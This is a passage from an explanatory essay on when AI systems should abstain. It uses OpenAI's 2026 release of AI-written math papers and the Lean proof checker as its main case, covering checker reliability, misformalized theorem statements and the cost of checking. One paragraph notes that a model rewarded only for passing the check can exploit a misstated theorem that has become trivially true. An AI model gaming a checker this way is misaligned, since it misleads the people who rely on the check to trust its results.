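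AA-Omniscience also provides little evidence about extrapolation. A model can't work out the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place from general principles, just as it can't infer a stranger's birthday, so it loses few right answers by abstaining. That makes it unsurprising that Gemini 3.1 Pro could avoid so many errors with such a small net loss of right answers.

A minority of the questions leave some room for inference. One asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a program applies the delete operator to a property reached through the keyword "super". A model that had never read the answer might still derive it from how the language treats invalid references. If abstention training made a model treat every fact it hadn't memorized as unknown, it would decline this question along with the one about coke. The overall score would hardly change, because such questions are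 rare, but a programmer who relied on the model for unfamiliar code would notice the loss.

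## Attempting everything and checking the result: mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics leave much more room for inference than questions of fact do. Nobody has published a solution for a model to recall, so a model that solves an open problem has extrapolated. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

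The model therefore made publishable progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted. A model that answered only when it expected to be right would have attempted few of these problems. OpenAI could let the model try them all because people, and increasingly computer programs, can check a proof.

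### How a proof checker works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A user writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

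Suppose a model is asked to prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the model has to supply a whole number m and show that n² = 2m + 1. Since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1, the right choice is m = 2k² + 2k. If the model makes a sign error and supplies 2k² − 2k, the two sides of the equation don't match and Lean rejects the proof, regardless of how confident the model was.

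Researchers give AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom, a problem in ordinary language. The model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A user who sees only accepted proofs gets either a checked answer or none, which looks like abstention but doesn't require the model to recognize its own mistakes.

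### What a confidence threshold would have cost

Suppose the model had known only that it succeeds on 9.3% of such problems. With a penalty of 1 point for an error, Chow's rule would have told it to decline all 4,000. The next table treats any posted progress as a right answer and everything else as a wrong one, and assumes a perfect checker:

| Policy | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
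|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release every attempt | 372 | 3,628 | −3,256 | −32,280 |
| Release only what the checker accepts | 372 | 0 | 372 | 372 |

Even if the model had judged its chances accurately, it would have kept only some of the results. If it had an 80% chance on each of 100 problems and a 7.5% chance on each of the other 3,900, it would attempt only the 100 and solve about 80. It would miss about 292 other successes because each of the remaining problems looks unlikely to succeed.

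With a perfect checker, the cost of trying replaces the penalty for an error. If a solution is worth V, and attempting and checking it costs a, the model should try whenever

p · V > a

where p is its chance of success. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which it posted progress. At $1,000 per attempt, even a 1% chance is worth taking if a solution is worth more than $100,000.

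But the checker has to be very reliable, especially when the model rarely succeeds. If a checker accepted 1% of wrong proofs, it would accept about 36 along with the 372 right ones, so 9% of accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model solved only 1% of the problems, the same checker would accept about 40 right proofs and 40 wrong ones.

### Papers without a formal check

Lean checked only part of the October release. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers that didn't. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs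 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

If OpenAI had posted only the papers with Lean code, it would have held back about 397 papers, including the three it withdrew. If the other 394 are right, holding them all back would make sense only with a penalty of more than about 131 points per error. If 20 of the 397 turn out to be wrong, that threshold falls to about 19 points. Posting the papers is easy to defend because experts will read them critically, and OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

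Errors can spread when a model's results depend on one another, as the withdrawals show. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the paper's proof relies on two others from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 86%. A complete Lean proof would have to include both supporting results, and Lean can list any assumptions the author left unproved.

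### The other 3,600 problems

When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI didn't mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) similarly objected that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure behind the October release. The total of about 4,000 problems only partly answers the first complaint.

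OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what the model returned on the roughly 3,600 problems without posted progress. The model may have admitted failure, written flawed proofs that were filtered out, or run out of time. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that it included the prompts only for those ten.

If the model usually reported failure, it could distinguish its successes from its failures fairly well even without a checker. If it usually returned a confident but flawed proof, separating good proofs from bad depended almost entirely on outside checks, and a user without them would receive almost ten bad proofs for every good one. The partial results slightly favor the first possibility. On about 100 problems, the papers claim to prove only special cases, so the system that produced them apparently distinguished what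 it had proved from what it had set out to prove, though the model may not have done so without help.

OpenAI's researchers have disclosed more about an earlier experimental model, which attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July of that year. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* records that the model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said the model knew it didn't have a correct solution to problem 6.

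Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The minimum is 2,112. Leaving the diagonal uncovered requires 4,048 tiles, which is easy to mistake for the minimum. A model that could recognize that it hadn't proved its answer would avoid this error without Lean.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one problem and Wei gave few details about the setup. The difference in difficulty between the problems was also unusually large. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged the five solved problems no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything any system had solved. The 4,000 problems from October would provide a better test, because they probably include many that the model nearly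 solved. OpenAI could run this test by publishing the model's stated confidence in each attempt along with the outcome.

### Checking the right statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant. Xena illustrates this with a formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formula is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it will reject any attempted proof.

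That mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, if the author accidentally adds conditions that no numbers can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. Rewarding a model only for passing the check does not discourage such proofs.

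Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of a paper. Xena counts 290 theorems in the October release that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumes it does would be wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

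Comparing the formal statement with the intended one can be quick or very laborious. Leech and colleagues describe a result from the release about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from mathlib, Lean's standard library. When Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no general family.

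In that case, Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of a group would probably make the classification false, and then no proof could pass. Attempts to prove or disprove a statement can therefore help find errors in it. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, relies mainly on human review but also plans to use AlphaProof, the company's theorem-proving system, to look for mistranslations. An unexpectedly easy disproof, like the one with zeros, would suggest a mistranslation.

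The checker can also be wrong. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof, though other programs can independently recheck an exported proof. In November, Xena reported that people had not yet finished the necessary tests on many of the October papers, but saw no reason to expect any to fail.

### What checking costs

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Checking a proof of that size still requires a powerful computer. Xena describes an attempt that ran out of memory and a check that succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores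 and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Human attention is harder to expand. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal code, but warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Definitions need particular care because later proofs depend on them and people have to read them to know what a theorem means.

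### Questions without a checker

Most questions of fact, medicine and law have no checker comparable to Lean. A reference book can confirm the heating value of coal coke, but someone who looks it up there doesn't need the model's answer. A wrong diagnosis may become apparent only after treatment has failed, and lawyers may disagree about a contract until a court decides. Tests can catch software errors, but only in the cases they cover. Having a second model check a doubtful answer is a weaker safeguard than a proof check, because both models may make the same mistake.

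Marcus also questions whether the October model's success is a step toward general intelligence. It could instead come from exploiting Lean and artificial training data in a field where programs can verify answers, with no benefit elsewhere. The mathematical results alone can't settle this. Even if the ability carries over to fields such as medicine, the policy of attempting everything would not, because a patient who receives ten diagnoses, nine of them wrong, has nothing like Lean's kernel to identify the right one.

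Admitting failure is also still useful in mathematics when a proof is written only in ordinary language. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof and posted its attempts. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts can review ten attempts, but if they had to read all 4,000 from October, they would spend most of their time on failures. A model that could accurately mark even half of its failed attempts would leave them about 1,800 fewer manuscripts to read.
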